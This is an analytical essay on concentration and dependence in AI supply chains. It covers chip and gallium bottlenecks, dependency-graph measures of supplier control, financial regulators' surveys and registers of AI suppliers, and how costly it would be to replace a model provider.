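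A supplier may not make the final decision about who can buy its products. ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to ship EUV machines to China, and Chinese gallium producers need one from their commerce ministry to export. Export licensing gives a government more power to block sales than to require them, and the company still chooses among the buyers the government allows.

### Bottlenecks as a place to regulate

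Akimitsu treats these bottlenecks mainly as a vulnerability, but an earlier paper treats them as an opportunity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is unusually easy to regulate. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they often need thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of electricity. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas it is much harder to stop people from copying an algorithm or a trained model. Regulators can also count chips and measure their capacity. Because a few companies dominate chip design, lithography and manufacturing, a government that can influence those companies could track the development of advanced AI and affect who gets to build it.

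*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) makes a similar case for companies that rent out computing power. Each serves many AI firms, so a regulator can reach all of them through one intermediary. The cloud company can also identify customers that use enough computing power to matter.

Whether a bottleneck is an opportunity or a threat depends partly on which government has authority over it. American officials can impose rules on American cloud companies but have to bargain over Chinese gallium. The most concentrated layer is also not necessarily the best place to regulate. A regulator that controls the supply of EUV machines can slow the growth of computing power, but it cannot distinguish computing used to train a dangerous model from computing used to recommend videos. A cloud company has a better chance of telling them apart, even though cloud has one of the lowest indices in Akimitsu's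 table.

The two views also lead to conflicting policies. Akimitsu wants governments to reduce the vulnerability by supporting new refineries with guaranteed purchases or minimum prices, and by stockpiling materials that are hard to replace. But every new supplier makes it harder to regulate AI by controlling a few companies. Using a bottleneck as leverage also encourages others to develop alternatives. Since China imposed its controls, companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and the US government has awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration facility in Louisiana that would recover gallium from industrial waste.

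Chinese gallium may be easier to replace than most bottlenecks. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all produced gallium until the 2010s, and Akimitsu says they stopped when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. Schnebele puts production capacity outside China at about 120,000 kilograms a year, of which producers use only about 9,000. The idle capacity could in theory meet American demand almost six times over, though Nassar and colleagues were unsure how quickly the closed plants could restart. No idle factory could replace ASML, but the index for lithography is only 2% higher than gallium's.

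## Dependency graphs: tracing applications back to their suppliers

A dependency graph records how the layers of AI provision connect, with arrows from suppliers to customers. An analyst needs these connections to work out which applications would stop working if a cloud company failed, because even a full set of market shares for models and cloud companies doesn't show them. The graph's nodes can be organisations, or the models and datasets they produce. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) calls a node's direct suppliers its parents. A node's ancestors are its parents, their suppliers, and so on upstream, and the node is a descendant of each of them.

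### Twelve applications, two models and two clouds

Suppose twelve companies each sell one application of equal size. Each has 8.3% of the market, so the HHI is 833 and the market looks very competitive. But nine of the applications run on model A and three on model B. Model A therefore has 75% of the use and model B has 25%, which gives an HHI of 5,625 + 625 = 6,250. Model A runs entirely on cloud C, while model B runs half its work on cloud C and half on cloud D. Cloud C therefore has 87.5% of the work and cloud D has 12.5%, which gives an HHI of 7,812.

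If C shut down, the nine applications on A would stop. The three on B could continue on D, provided D doubled its capacity.

If B instead ran entirely on C, and A sent five-sixths of its work to C and one-sixth to D, C would still have 87.5% and D 12.5%. The market shares and all three indices would therefore be the same in both arrangements. But if C shut down in this one, only the three applications on B would lose all access to a model. The nine on A could still reach one through D, though D would need six times its capacity to serve them fully.

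Suppose that in the first arrangement an intermediary, M, buys access to model A and resells it to five of the nine applications. A survey that asked the twelve companies who supplies their AI would get five answers of M, four of A and three of B. M would look like the largest supplier, with 42%, and A would appear to have a third of the market instead of three-quarters. The five companies that buy from M may not know that A is involved. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a company usually knows its direct suppliers and sometimes their suppliers, but rarely the whole graph.

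An intermediary can also reduce dependence. If M could switch its customers to model B, they could keep operating without A. Cloudflare (2025), for example, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as providers available through its AI Gateway, which sits between applications and models. To judge whether such a service makes its customers safer, an analyst has to check whether they can actually switch developers.

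### Five ways to rank the suppliers

Researchers have several formulas for picking out the important nodes in a graph. Applied to the first arrangement, with M included, they disagree.

| Node | Descendants | Betweenness | PageRank | SpringRank | Applications that stop without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud C | 15 | 0 | 10.0 | 3 | 9 |
| Cloud D | 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 8.9 | 2 | 9 |
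| Model B | 3 | 6 | 3.6 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediary M | 5 | 10 | 5.3 | 1 | 5 |

The number of descendants is the simplest. C has fifteen, namely both models, M and all twelve applications.

Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others:

betweenness of v = sum over all pairs (s, t) of (shortest paths from s to t through v) / (all shortest paths from s to t)

This graph has at most one path between any two nodes, so a node's betweenness is its number of ancestors times its number of descendants. A and M both score 10 (1 × 10 and 2 × 5). C scores zero because the graph has nothing upstream of it. If the analyst added a chipmaker that supplies C, C's score would rise to 15, but its hold over the applications would not change. Betweenness therefore depends heavily on where the analyst stops mapping the supply chain.

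PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, gives a node a high score if high-scoring nodes point to it. To rank suppliers, one reverses the arrows so that each customer passes its score upstream:

score of v = 1 + 0.85 × sum over v's customers u of (score of u / number of u's suppliers)

Each application scores 1, so M scores 1 + 0.85 × 5 = 5.25, and A scores 1 + 0.85 × (4 + 5.25) = 8.9. C has the highest score, 10.0. If the analyst forgets to reverse the arrows, scores flow from suppliers to customers, and C ties with D for last place, below every application.

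SpringRank treats each arrow as a spring that tries to hold a supplier exactly one level above its customer. It chooses the levels that minimise

sum over all arrows of (supplier's level − customer's level − 1)²

Here all the springs can rest at their natural length. C and D are both on level 3, even though every application would keep running without D, because SpringRank measures how far upstream a node is and not how much anyone needs it.

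Of the five tests, the removal test comes closest to measuring control in the sense of being able to cut people off. It counts the applications that lose every route to a working model when a node is deleted. Removing either C or A stops nine applications, and removing D stops none. But the arrows don't show whether B needs both of its clouds or only one. The example assumes that either is enough. If B kept its data on D and did its computing on C, it would need both, so removing C would stop all twelve applications and removing D would stop three.

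The test also counts any alternative route, however poor, so it does not measure how well a substitute would work. And a supplier can do harm without withdrawing, as when a developer changes a model without notice. Hopkins and colleagues call it "dispersed control" when nothing downstream can reverse such a change.

### From a catalogue of models to a map of companies

A group centred at Stanford released the first large public graph of this kind in March 2023. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2024) reports that by October 2024 the graph covered 568 assets from 117 organisations: 112 datasets, 359 models and 97 applications. The links between them included technical and social dependencies. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority and the 2024 AI Index, a yearly statistical report, both drew on the graph.

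The catalogue lists only 97 applications, so it is much better evidence about who makes models than about who relies on them. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, used a later version with 418 models. They found that the number of organisations that had released a model grew from a handful before 2021 to more than 150 in 2024, and describe model production as decentralising. But the eight most prolific organisations released about half of the models. Such counts give equal weight to a model with no dependents and one with thousands, so production could decentralise while dependence became more concentrated.

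Cen and colleagues automated the collection and made organisations the nodes. Their software starts from 36 "seeds", mostly model developers. For every month since November 2022, it runs eight Google searches on each seed, combining its name with words such as "partnership" and "acquisition", and collects at most 60 results. A language model reads each page twice to extract pairs of organisations and label the type, status and direction of each relationship, with a supporting passage from the page. The researchers merge different names for the same organisation, drop organisations that appear fewer than three times, and count relationships of the same type and direction between the same pair at most once per month. This leaves 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links up to the end of October 2026.

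A test of the extraction compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with the original pages. Forty-five were right on all five fields checked: the page title, the two names, the type of relationship and its status. One had the wrong status, and the other four could not be checked. That is a good result, though a sample this small is compatible with an error rate of about one in ten. The test did not check the direction of each relationship, which matters most in a dependency graph because reversing an arrow turns a customer into a supplier. It also could not reveal relationships that the software missed.

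### Who leads, and who was searched for

The table gives the top two organisations on each measure. The middle column covers most kinds of relationship, including investments, partnerships and ownership. The last column covers only "provisions", in which one organisation supplies another with inputs such as chips, computing or model access.

| Measure | Most relationships | Provisions only |
|---|---|---|
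| Number of links | Google 1,345, Nvidia 1,163 | Google 426, Microsoft 331 |
| Betweenness | Google 0.163, Nvidia 0.120 | Google 0.072, Microsoft 0.051 |
| PageRank | OpenAI 0.051, Nvidia 0.044 | OpenAI 0.033, Microsoft 0.028 |
| Descendants within two steps | Nvidia 1,817, Google 1,773 | Google 1,019, Amazon 1,018 |
| SpringRank | | TSMC 1.60, Groq 1.41 |

Cen and colleagues list the fifteen organisations with the most links in each column, and all the organisations in both lists are seeds. The researchers chose seeds they already considered important, so this doesn't make the lists wrong. But the lists can't show that Snowflake, a data company that ranks eighth in the first list, matters more to AI than Oracle or TSMC, whose names the software never searched for. Even among links about semiconductors, TSMC has 52 and Nvidia has 238, although TSMC makes Nvidia's chips.

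SpringRank puts TSMC first, but the next four are Groq, Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN, which all outrank Nvidia despite being much smaller. They resemble cloud D, which is far upstream but easy to do without. The search design probably contributes to their high ranks, because it finds such companies mainly when they deal with a seed, often as its supplier, and doesn't look for their own suppliers.

The middle column also mixes customers and suppliers among its descendants, because it includes relationships whose arrows run in opposite directions. The arrow for a provision runs from supplier to user, while the arrow for a "one-sided dependency", the fourth most common type of relationship, runs from user to supplier. For example, an arrow runs from the Korean conglomerate SK Group to Nvidia because SK's chipmaking subsidiary uses Nvidia's software. The last column avoids this mixture, so it is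 the better guide to who supplies whom.

PageRank scores still need careful interpretation there. Nvidia's score for provisions is 0.011, a third of OpenAI's, although Nvidia has more descendants within two steps (1,017, compared with 852 for OpenAI). One would expect this if scores flow along the arrows towards customers, as they do in the version that ranks cloud C last.

### When a path is not a dependence

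The dataset contains dependencies that a survey of direct suppliers could miss. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft Azure, so a survey might record only Microsoft as its supplier.

But other paths in the same data don't show that an application depends on the supplier. One runs from OpenAI to Google Cloud to the software company Adobe. The first link exists because OpenAI offers its models on Google Cloud, and the second because Adobe uses what Google calls "our AI models". Adobe might therefore be unaffected if OpenAI withdrew. Another path runs from OpenAI through ByteDance to the car brand OMODA & JAECOO, whose dashboard assistant runs on ByteDance's own model. In each case, one node represents a company that both uses OpenAI's models and supplies its own, so the path joins the two activities.

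The difficulty doesn't arise in the twelve-application example because every company in it does one thing. Avoiding it for real companies would require a graph whose nodes are particular models and services, as in the Stanford catalogue. Until someone builds one on the scale of the 2026 dataset, the thousand or so descendants of Google, Amazon and Nvidia are best treated as companies that might depend on them.

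Counting only two steps also leaves out some dependents. For cloud C, it finds ten of the fifteen descendants and misses the five applications behind M. Following every path to its end would not be much use on the real data either, because the data contains loops. Microsoft supplies OpenAI with computing and OpenAI supplies Microsoft with models, so each is a descendant of the other, and everything below one is also below the other.

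To look for chokepoints, Cen and colleagues use an algorithm that sorts organisations into clusters with many links inside them, then count each organisation's neighbours in other clusters. Google has 574, OpenAI 496 and Microsoft 459. Cen and colleagues conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies. That may well be true, but the counts don't establish it, and the researchers don't report a removal test. About 55% of all links run between clusters, so there could be many routes that bypass any one company, and the counts don't show whether a neighbour would lose anything it needs.

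### Is the network becoming more concentrated?

Cen and colleagues' concentration indices come from the same data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the HHI is 0.054 for computing and hardware, 0.036 for models and 0.020 for all relationships. The top tenth of the 3,677 companies, about 368, hold 80% of the relationships. This is a much larger group than the three developers that receive 95% of API spending in Menlo Ventures' survey.

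The indices also have a lower ceiling than an ordinary HHI. Every relationship has a company at each end, so a company's share must be its share of all the ends for the shares to add up to one. A company that took part in every relationship, each time with a different small partner, would hold half of the ends, and the HHI would be about 0.25. So 0.054 is closer to domination by a single company than it looks on a scale that runs to 1.

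These shares reflect publicity more than trade, because the researchers count each type of relationship once for every month it appears in the news. Microsoft and OpenAI have an investment link in 48 months, a partnership link in 47 and a provision link in 39, which adds up to at least 134 links for one pair of companies. A ten-year supply contract that made the news once adds only one link, regardless of its value.

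A rough calculation suggests that searching for 36 seed names does not produce the concentration by itself. If every relationship joined a seed to some small partner, and all the seeds had equally many relationships, each seed would hold 1/72 of the relationship ends and the network would have the same index as 144 equal companies. The actual index for models corresponds to about 28 equal companies. Some seeds have far more publicised relationships than others, and the limit of 60 search results per seed per month may hide part of the difference.

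Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising. They report that the Gini coefficient, the top tenth's share and 1/HHI all trended roughly upward between December 2022 and June 2026. But 1/HHI is the effective number of companies, so a rise in it means the network became less concentrated by that measure. Unless the label is a mistake, the 1/HHI trend doesn't support their conclusion.

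They are compatible with one another, though. The number of companies in the data rose steadily over the same period, and adding many small companies tends to raise the Gini and lower the HHI, as happened when a hundred tiny hosts entered the invented market of five. The top tenth's share can rise for the same reason, because a tenth of a larger total includes more companies. The evidence therefore supports the claim that relationships became more unequally distributed, but not the paper's explanation that activity is growing faster among the largest companies than at the fringe, which would normally have raised the HHI.

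### How many links are missing

News reports and press releases leave out most commercial relationships. In *AI Supply Chains* (2025), a talk about the project, Cen said the team deliberately relied on public data to show how much confidentiality clauses hide. A study of the chip industry gives some idea of the scale.

*Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search archived pages from chip companies' websites for suppliers, partners and owners. It then compared the supply links with those in S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. Among companies that appear in both sources, the websites yielded 1,692 links and S&P had 3,031, with only 380 links in both.

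Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from this kind of overlap. The websites yielded 380 of S&P's 3,031 links, or about one in eight. If they reveal one in eight of all the links that exist, the total is

1,692 × 3,031 / 380 ≈ 13,500

and the two sources together contain about a third of it. The estimate is crude. A relationship that a company advertises is also more likely to reach a database, which would make the true total larger. Mistaken links, and the different periods that the two sources cover, would make it smaller. But tax records from several countries, which come close to a full census, show that companies have 30 to 50 links on average, so a large shortfall is plausible.

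The gaps can also include critical suppliers. The web archive that Köse and colleagues used had no pages from TSMC, apparently because of a technical fault. They noticed and collected the company's press releases separately, but they might have missed the gap if the company were less famous.

Outdated links are a problem too. In the tax records, more than half of the links change from one year to the next. Cen and colleagues exclude relationships that a document describes as ended, but companies probably announce the start of a deal more often than its end. A map built from four years of news is therefore likely to include suppliers that their customers have already left.

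Köse and colleagues use betweenness as their indicator of bottlenecks. Nvidia's betweenness has risen sharply since 2022 and TSMC's has risen since 2020, which is consistent with their well-known importance in AI chips. But average betweenness fell in most regions during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, when one would expect bottlenecks to stand out. Köse and colleagues cannot explain the fall, but suggest that the shortage may have broken up established hierarchies or changed which relationships companies formed or reported. Until someone explains it, a rise in betweenness is weak evidence that customers have become more dependent.

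### Evidence from software and supplier lists

Researchers can trace software dependencies without relying on announcements. An application's code usually comes with a list of the packages it needs, and each package has its own list, so a program can follow the chain. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) traced these chains for open-source packages used with language models and found 13,486 packages with 28,704 dependencies. The five most connected packages had an average of 1,207 dependents. On average, a critical security flaw reached 142 packages at the second layer of dependence.

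Even if a thousand projects depend on an open-source package, its authors have limited power over them. They can spread a flaw through an update, but they cannot easily take the package away, because anyone who has a copy can keep using it, much as with an open-weight model.

Models are harder to trace than packages. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and software. Only 2,008 listed the models they used. Ma and colleagues could identify packages from standard files, but for models and datasets they depended largely on what developers chose to write.

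Reading the code by hand works on a small scale. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) examined 149 Android apps and found OpenAI's models in 111, Google's in 41 and Anthropic's in 5, with some apps using models from several developers. Those figures are out of date, because Anthropic has since become much more popular with business customers, but the method could be repeated. For AI agents, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that almost all the systems it covers rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and that this makes evaluation simpler because testers can concentrate on a few models.

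Privacy law provides another source. Under European rules, a company that handles personal data for its customers must tell them which other companies, known as subprocessors, it passes the data to. Many companies publish the list. UpGuard (2025), which sells software for checking suppliers, found public lists for 147 of the 250 software vendors that its customers monitor most. OpenAI was on 36% of the lists, Google's AI services on 10% and Anthropic on 9%. UpGuard left out Microsoft's AI services, partly because they were often OpenAI's models delivered through Azure.

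These lists can expose surprising dependencies. Google's *Big Sur AI Subprocessors* (2025) names OpenAI and Microsoft Azure as suppliers of language-model inference for one of Google's own products. A customer who bought that product to avoid relying on OpenAI would still be relying on it. The list does not show whether Azure runs OpenAI's models or another developer's. A removal test depends on this information, because the two suppliers could be independent routes or two routes to the same developer.

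Many lists are also incomplete. The privacy company DataGrail studied 2,400 software providers and found that 63.6% of those that prominently advertise AI name no outside AI supplier in their legal documents, according to VentureBeat's *DataGrail report finds your vendor may be sending data to AI models* (2026). Some may have no outside supplier to name because they run their own models or open-weight ones. DataGrail's chief executive is confident the gaps are real because its researchers also checked product documentation, code and technical connections, but the company sells tools for managing this risk. A vendor that sends no personal data to a model may also have no duty to list the model's supplier. Outsiders can do little about such gaps, but financial regulators can require the firms they supervise to report their suppliers.

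## What financial regulators ask firms about their AI suppliers

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise Britain's banks, insurers and investment firms, survey financial firms about their AI every two years. The fourth edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), came out on 26 October. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, up from 35% two years earlier. The table compares the new results, as Wraight and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) report them, with those of the third edition, which has the same title (Bank of England, 2024).

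| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| AI systems of high materiality | 16% | 7% |
| High-materiality systems from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |
| Top three cloud suppliers' share | 73% | 79% (cloud and compute) |

In 2022, 58% of firms used AI, and outside suppliers provided 17% of systems. The regulators warn against comparing survey years directly, because different firms responded and the scope of the survey changed.

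Materiality is each firm's own rating of how much a system matters. In 2024 the regulators told firms to consider factors such as the number of customers affected and the potential impact on the firm's solvency. That year, firms were about equally likely to give a high rating to an outside supplier's system and to one of their own. By 2026 they were more likely to give a high rating to an outside supplier's system. If 7% of all systems have high materiality and outside suppliers provide 53% of those, then high-materiality systems from outside suppliers make up 3.7% of all systems. Since outside suppliers provide 39% of all systems, about 9.5% of theirs have high materiality, compared with 5.4% of in-house systems.

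Dependence on outside suppliers therefore seems to be growing most for the systems whose failure would do the most harm, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The ten firms with the most AI systems reported 43% of the total, so a change of policy at a few of them could move every percentage in the table that counts systems. The total number of high-materiality systems rose, and the share from outside suppliers went from 35% to 53%, so the number from outside suppliers must have risen by at least half. But the number of responding firms rose by two-thirds, so the number per firm may not have risen.

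Firms also know less about third-party AI systems than about in-house ones. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems, while 77% claimed it of in-house systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. A bank that knows so little about a product may not know whose model is inside it.

### Counting mentions

The 79% for cloud and compute is a share of the supplier relationships that firms reported, not of their spending. In the 2024 survey, for example, regulators asked each firm to list its top three suppliers of cloud computing, models and data, then counted how often each supplier was named. The three leading suppliers in each category received 73% of the mentions for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. In 2022, the shares were somewhat above 73% for cloud, 18% for models and 25% for data.

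Each mention of a supplier counts equally, whatever the firm uses it for. Suppose sixty firms name developer X, whose model drafts their emails, and five of the largest banks name developer Y, whose model screens their payments for fraud. X has twelve times as many mentions, but Y could do far more damage by withdrawing. The regulators also collected ratings of importance, but they published them by system, not by supplier, so readers cannot use them to correct the shares.

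The shares are even harder to interpret because firms can name at most three suppliers. If every firm names three model suppliers, a 44% share for the leading three means that the average firm names 1.3 of them. Nearly every firm could then name at least one leader, or 44% of firms could name all three and the rest none. If every firm names only one supplier, 44% of firms use a leader.

One can still calculate a minimum HHI by dividing the top three's share equally:

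cloud and compute, 2026: 3 × 26.3² ≈ 2,080

models, 2024: 3 × 14.7² ≈ 645

The first figure is above the US threshold of 1,800, but an index of mentions can be lower even when every bank would be hurt more by its supplier's failure. If every bank used the same three clouds and could move its work freely among them, the index would be 3,333. If ten clouds each served a tenth of the banks, and those banks couldn't switch, it would be 1,000.

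### From counting uses to measuring dependence

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities but cannot bind them. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of its members, which received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collect data on AI adoption. Many ask firms whether they use AI from outside suppliers, but only a few ask how critical it is. So even officials with direct access to firms know much less about which suppliers firms could not do without than about how widely firms use AI.

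The Board proposes that authorities assess AI suppliers under four headings: criticality, concentration, substitutability and systemic relevance. It separates direct indicators from proxies. The table shows one way to measure each heading numerically.

| Heading | Possible direct count | Possible source | Tempting proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Vital functions that would stop without the supplier | Firms' own assessments, checked by supervisors | Spending on the supplier |
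| Concentration | Share of firms, or of their assets, relying on the supplier | Surveys and contract registers | The supplier's share of the general AI market |
| Substitutability | Vital functions for which the firm has tested a replacement | Exit plans and test records | Number of rival suppliers |
| Systemic relevance | Payments, loans or trades that would stop across the sector | The other three, plus data on each firm's role in the system | Number of large banks among its customers |

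A firm's spending on an AI supplier is a poor measure of how critical that supplier is, just as gallium's price is a poor guide to how much a chipmaker needs it. A bank might pay very little for a model that approves every card payment. Regulators can measure concentration directly, but the result depends on whether they count firms or assets. A supplier to three hundred small lenders has more customers than a supplier to three giant banks, but the giant banks may hold more assets.

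Substitutability and systemic relevance are harder to measure. Until a firm has tried to switch suppliers, it can only estimate whether a substitute would work, and the number of rival suppliers doesn't settle the question. Regulators can't measure systemic relevance by adding up firms' own ratings, because a use can be minor for each firm and still matter for the sector. If fifty banks each rate their programming assistant as low materiality, but all fifty assistants run on one model, a flaw in that model could put the same mistake into every bank's software.

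Authorities told the Board about several practical obstacles. They have no agreed definition of AI. Some use the OECD's or the EU's, some have their own, and a few have none, which makes it hard to compare countries. They also find it difficult to judge which AI services are critical, and they worry about the cost of collecting the information. Participation is voluntary in most of the reporting exercises, and most authorities run them irregularly. General data on suppliers and computer failures often don't distinguish AI from other technology. The Board also notes that global technology companies increasingly sell both models and the infrastructure to run them. An authority that measures the two separately could miss how much a firm depends on one company.

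Regulators can't get better information by improving their questions if firms don't know the answers. The Bank of England and the FCA set up an AI Consortium in 2025 to get input from people in the industry and elsewhere, according to the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February say that firms can have limited information about how a model is designed, how its performance changes and when the supplier will update it. By June, a workshop had concluded that firms have few alternatives for models and computing power, according to that month's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The workshop relied partly on a survey of its leaders' professional contacts, which is weak evidence. It also called for a shared understanding of firms' relationships with AI suppliers,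 which the regulators' own survey evidently had not provided.

### The EU's register of contracts

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and most other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts for digital services and make it available to their supervisors. For each contract, the firm must record the supplier, the type of service and whether the service supports a critical or important function. If it does, the firm must also record how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether the firm has an exit plan, and which subcontractors the service effectively depends on.

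Suppose a bank buys a fraud checker from a software company that runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure. The bank might name only the software company in a survey, but if fraud checking is a critical or important function, the register should also list Microsoft and OpenAI further up the chain. By joining thousands of such registers, supervisors could map dependencies far more completely than they could from press releases, then remove a supplier from the map to test which functions would stop without it.

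The register's standard list of service types has no entry for AI, so a firm may file a model under software, data analysis or cloud, and the supervisor has to recognise the supplier's name to identify it as AI. A vendor that adds an AI assistant to office software the firm already buys may not need a new contract, so the assistant may not appear in the register. The firm knows only what the vendor discloses about its own suppliers. Outside researchers can't check any of this because the registers are confidential.

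### No specialist AI developer on the lists

Both Britain and the EU select a few suppliers for direct oversight. In Britain, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists the nine designated as of 17 November 2026. The first four, designated in July, are subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle that sell cloud services. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November.

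OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the nine. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models but are on the list because of their cloud businesses. The EU's first list, from November 2025, named nineteen suppliers. It also included the big cloud companies but no specialist AI developer, though the European authorities have to update it every year.

The absence has innocent explanations. Many financial firms reach a model through a cloud company, so they report the cloud company as their supplier. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board thought financial firms were making only limited use of generative AI for critical functions. The process is also slow. The first British designations came eighteen months after the rules took effect in January 2025. The Bank of England has since become more worried, and its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that advances in AI were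 helping to tie the financial system together through common technologies and providers.

Overseeing the cloud company only partly substitutes for overseeing the developer. British oversight covers the resilience of particular services that the financial system relies on, not a supplier's whole business. Regulators might therefore confirm that Amazon's data centres can survive a power cut, but still have little say if Anthropic retired a Claude model that a bank uses through Amazon. Banks remain responsible for planning for such a retirement.

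The lists are also a poor guide to how many suppliers matter. The government expects to designate only a small number of suppliers, and it chooses them for their importance to finance, whether or not they supply AI. Suppliers on the same list can also depend on each other. Form3, which handles payments, runs its service on several clouds at once, probably including some on the same list.

### What other sectors could copy

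The questions would be easy to reuse in other sectors. A health ministry could ask hospitals to name the developer and the host of every AI system that patients' care depends on, and to say when they last tried an alternative. Even this would improve on the British survey, because the answers would link each supplier to a specific use and separate developers from hosts.

The powers and records behind these questions are harder to copy than the questions themselves. Financial regulators have a list of every licensed firm, so they know how many failed to answer. They can demand documents and send in inspectors, and their firms were already used to identifying critical functions and keeping records of outsourced work. Hospitals and electricity companies often have a regulator with comparable powers, but most software companies do not. Officials therefore have the least access in some of the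 industries that use AI most. Computing and publishing firms have some of the highest rates of AI use in the US Census figures, and technology companies are prominent among the biggest spenders in Ramp's data.

In those industries, questioning the suppliers might take less work. Menlo Ventures estimates that three developers receive about 95% of American businesses' API spending, so a government could learn a good deal by requiring them to report their customers by industry and size. Cloud companies and software vendors would have to report too, because a developer may not know who uses its model through them. But none of these suppliers could report how long a customer would take to replace them.

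## How replaceable a provider is

A customer that has never had to replace a provider can only guess how hard it would be. The withdrawal test turns that guess into a number. It compares the value users get from AI now with the value they would get if one provider left and its customers moved to their next best option:

control = 1 − (value without the provider / value with it)

Suppose every user gets the same value from AI. One provider has half the market, and its customers' next best option is 95% as good. If it left, half of all users would lose 5% of their value, so the total value would fall by 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%. Another provider has a tenth of the market, but its customers' next best option is only 40% as good. If it left, the total value would fall by 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. The smaller provider has more than twice as much control as the larger one, with a fifth of its market share.

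Unlike the removal test for dependency graphs, the withdrawal test accounts for how good the substitute is, but it requires far more information. The example assumes that customers switch instantly and for free, and that rivals have enough capacity to serve them. In practice, the result depends on the capability gap between the withdrawn model and the next best one, rivals' spare capacity, the cost of switching, and how long switching takes.

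### The gap to the next model

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many standard tests into one score. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, it reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. By this measure, a customer who lost access to Fable 5.2 in late November would have had an almost equal substitute.

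GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 is five points below 174, which is roughly four months of progress, since Epoch AI puts the recent rise in the best score at about 14 points a year. Converting points into time is safer than dividing 169 by 174 and concluding that GPT-6 Astra was 97% as good. The index has no natural zero, and Demirer and colleagues warn that a point on a capability index may not be worth the same amount everywhere on the scale.

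How much a customer loses by falling back to a model four months behind depends on the work. In late 2025, the models people used for programming on OpenRouter averaged 0.51 on Demirer and colleagues' capability index, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. The best available model scored above 0.7. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) estimated in August that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that were not state of the art. Most of that work could continue without the leading model, but a mathematician or a security researcher might have no comparable substitute.

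The best open-weight model matters most as a fallback, because its developer can't withdraw it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points. The four-month figure may understate the gap, since Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

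Estimates of the lag for particular skills are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photos. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. The private figure is probably the better guide for a company whose tasks are not on any public test.

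### What it costs to switch

Switching providers during a long conversation adds processing that is easy to measure. The new provider has to process the whole history from the beginning, whereas the old one stores its work on the earlier text and usually charges less for that text as a result. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a small open-weight model on a laptop's graphics chip. A request with 65,536 tokens of history took 48 seconds from scratch and 0.2 seconds with stored work.

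Although the ratio is large, the amount of money is small. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens, and at that price sending the same history to a new provider would cost about 33 cents. The customer would pay this once per conversation, after which the new provider could store its own work.

Switching providers probably costs a business money because it has to change and retest its software. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers use different formats for letting a model operate other programs, so a customer who switches has to adapt its code. A shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, reduces this work. But providers increasingly store customers' data and their agents' memories, which are harder to move, so switching could become more difficult even as tokens get cheaper. Some businesses switch despite these costs. *The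 Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a report that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

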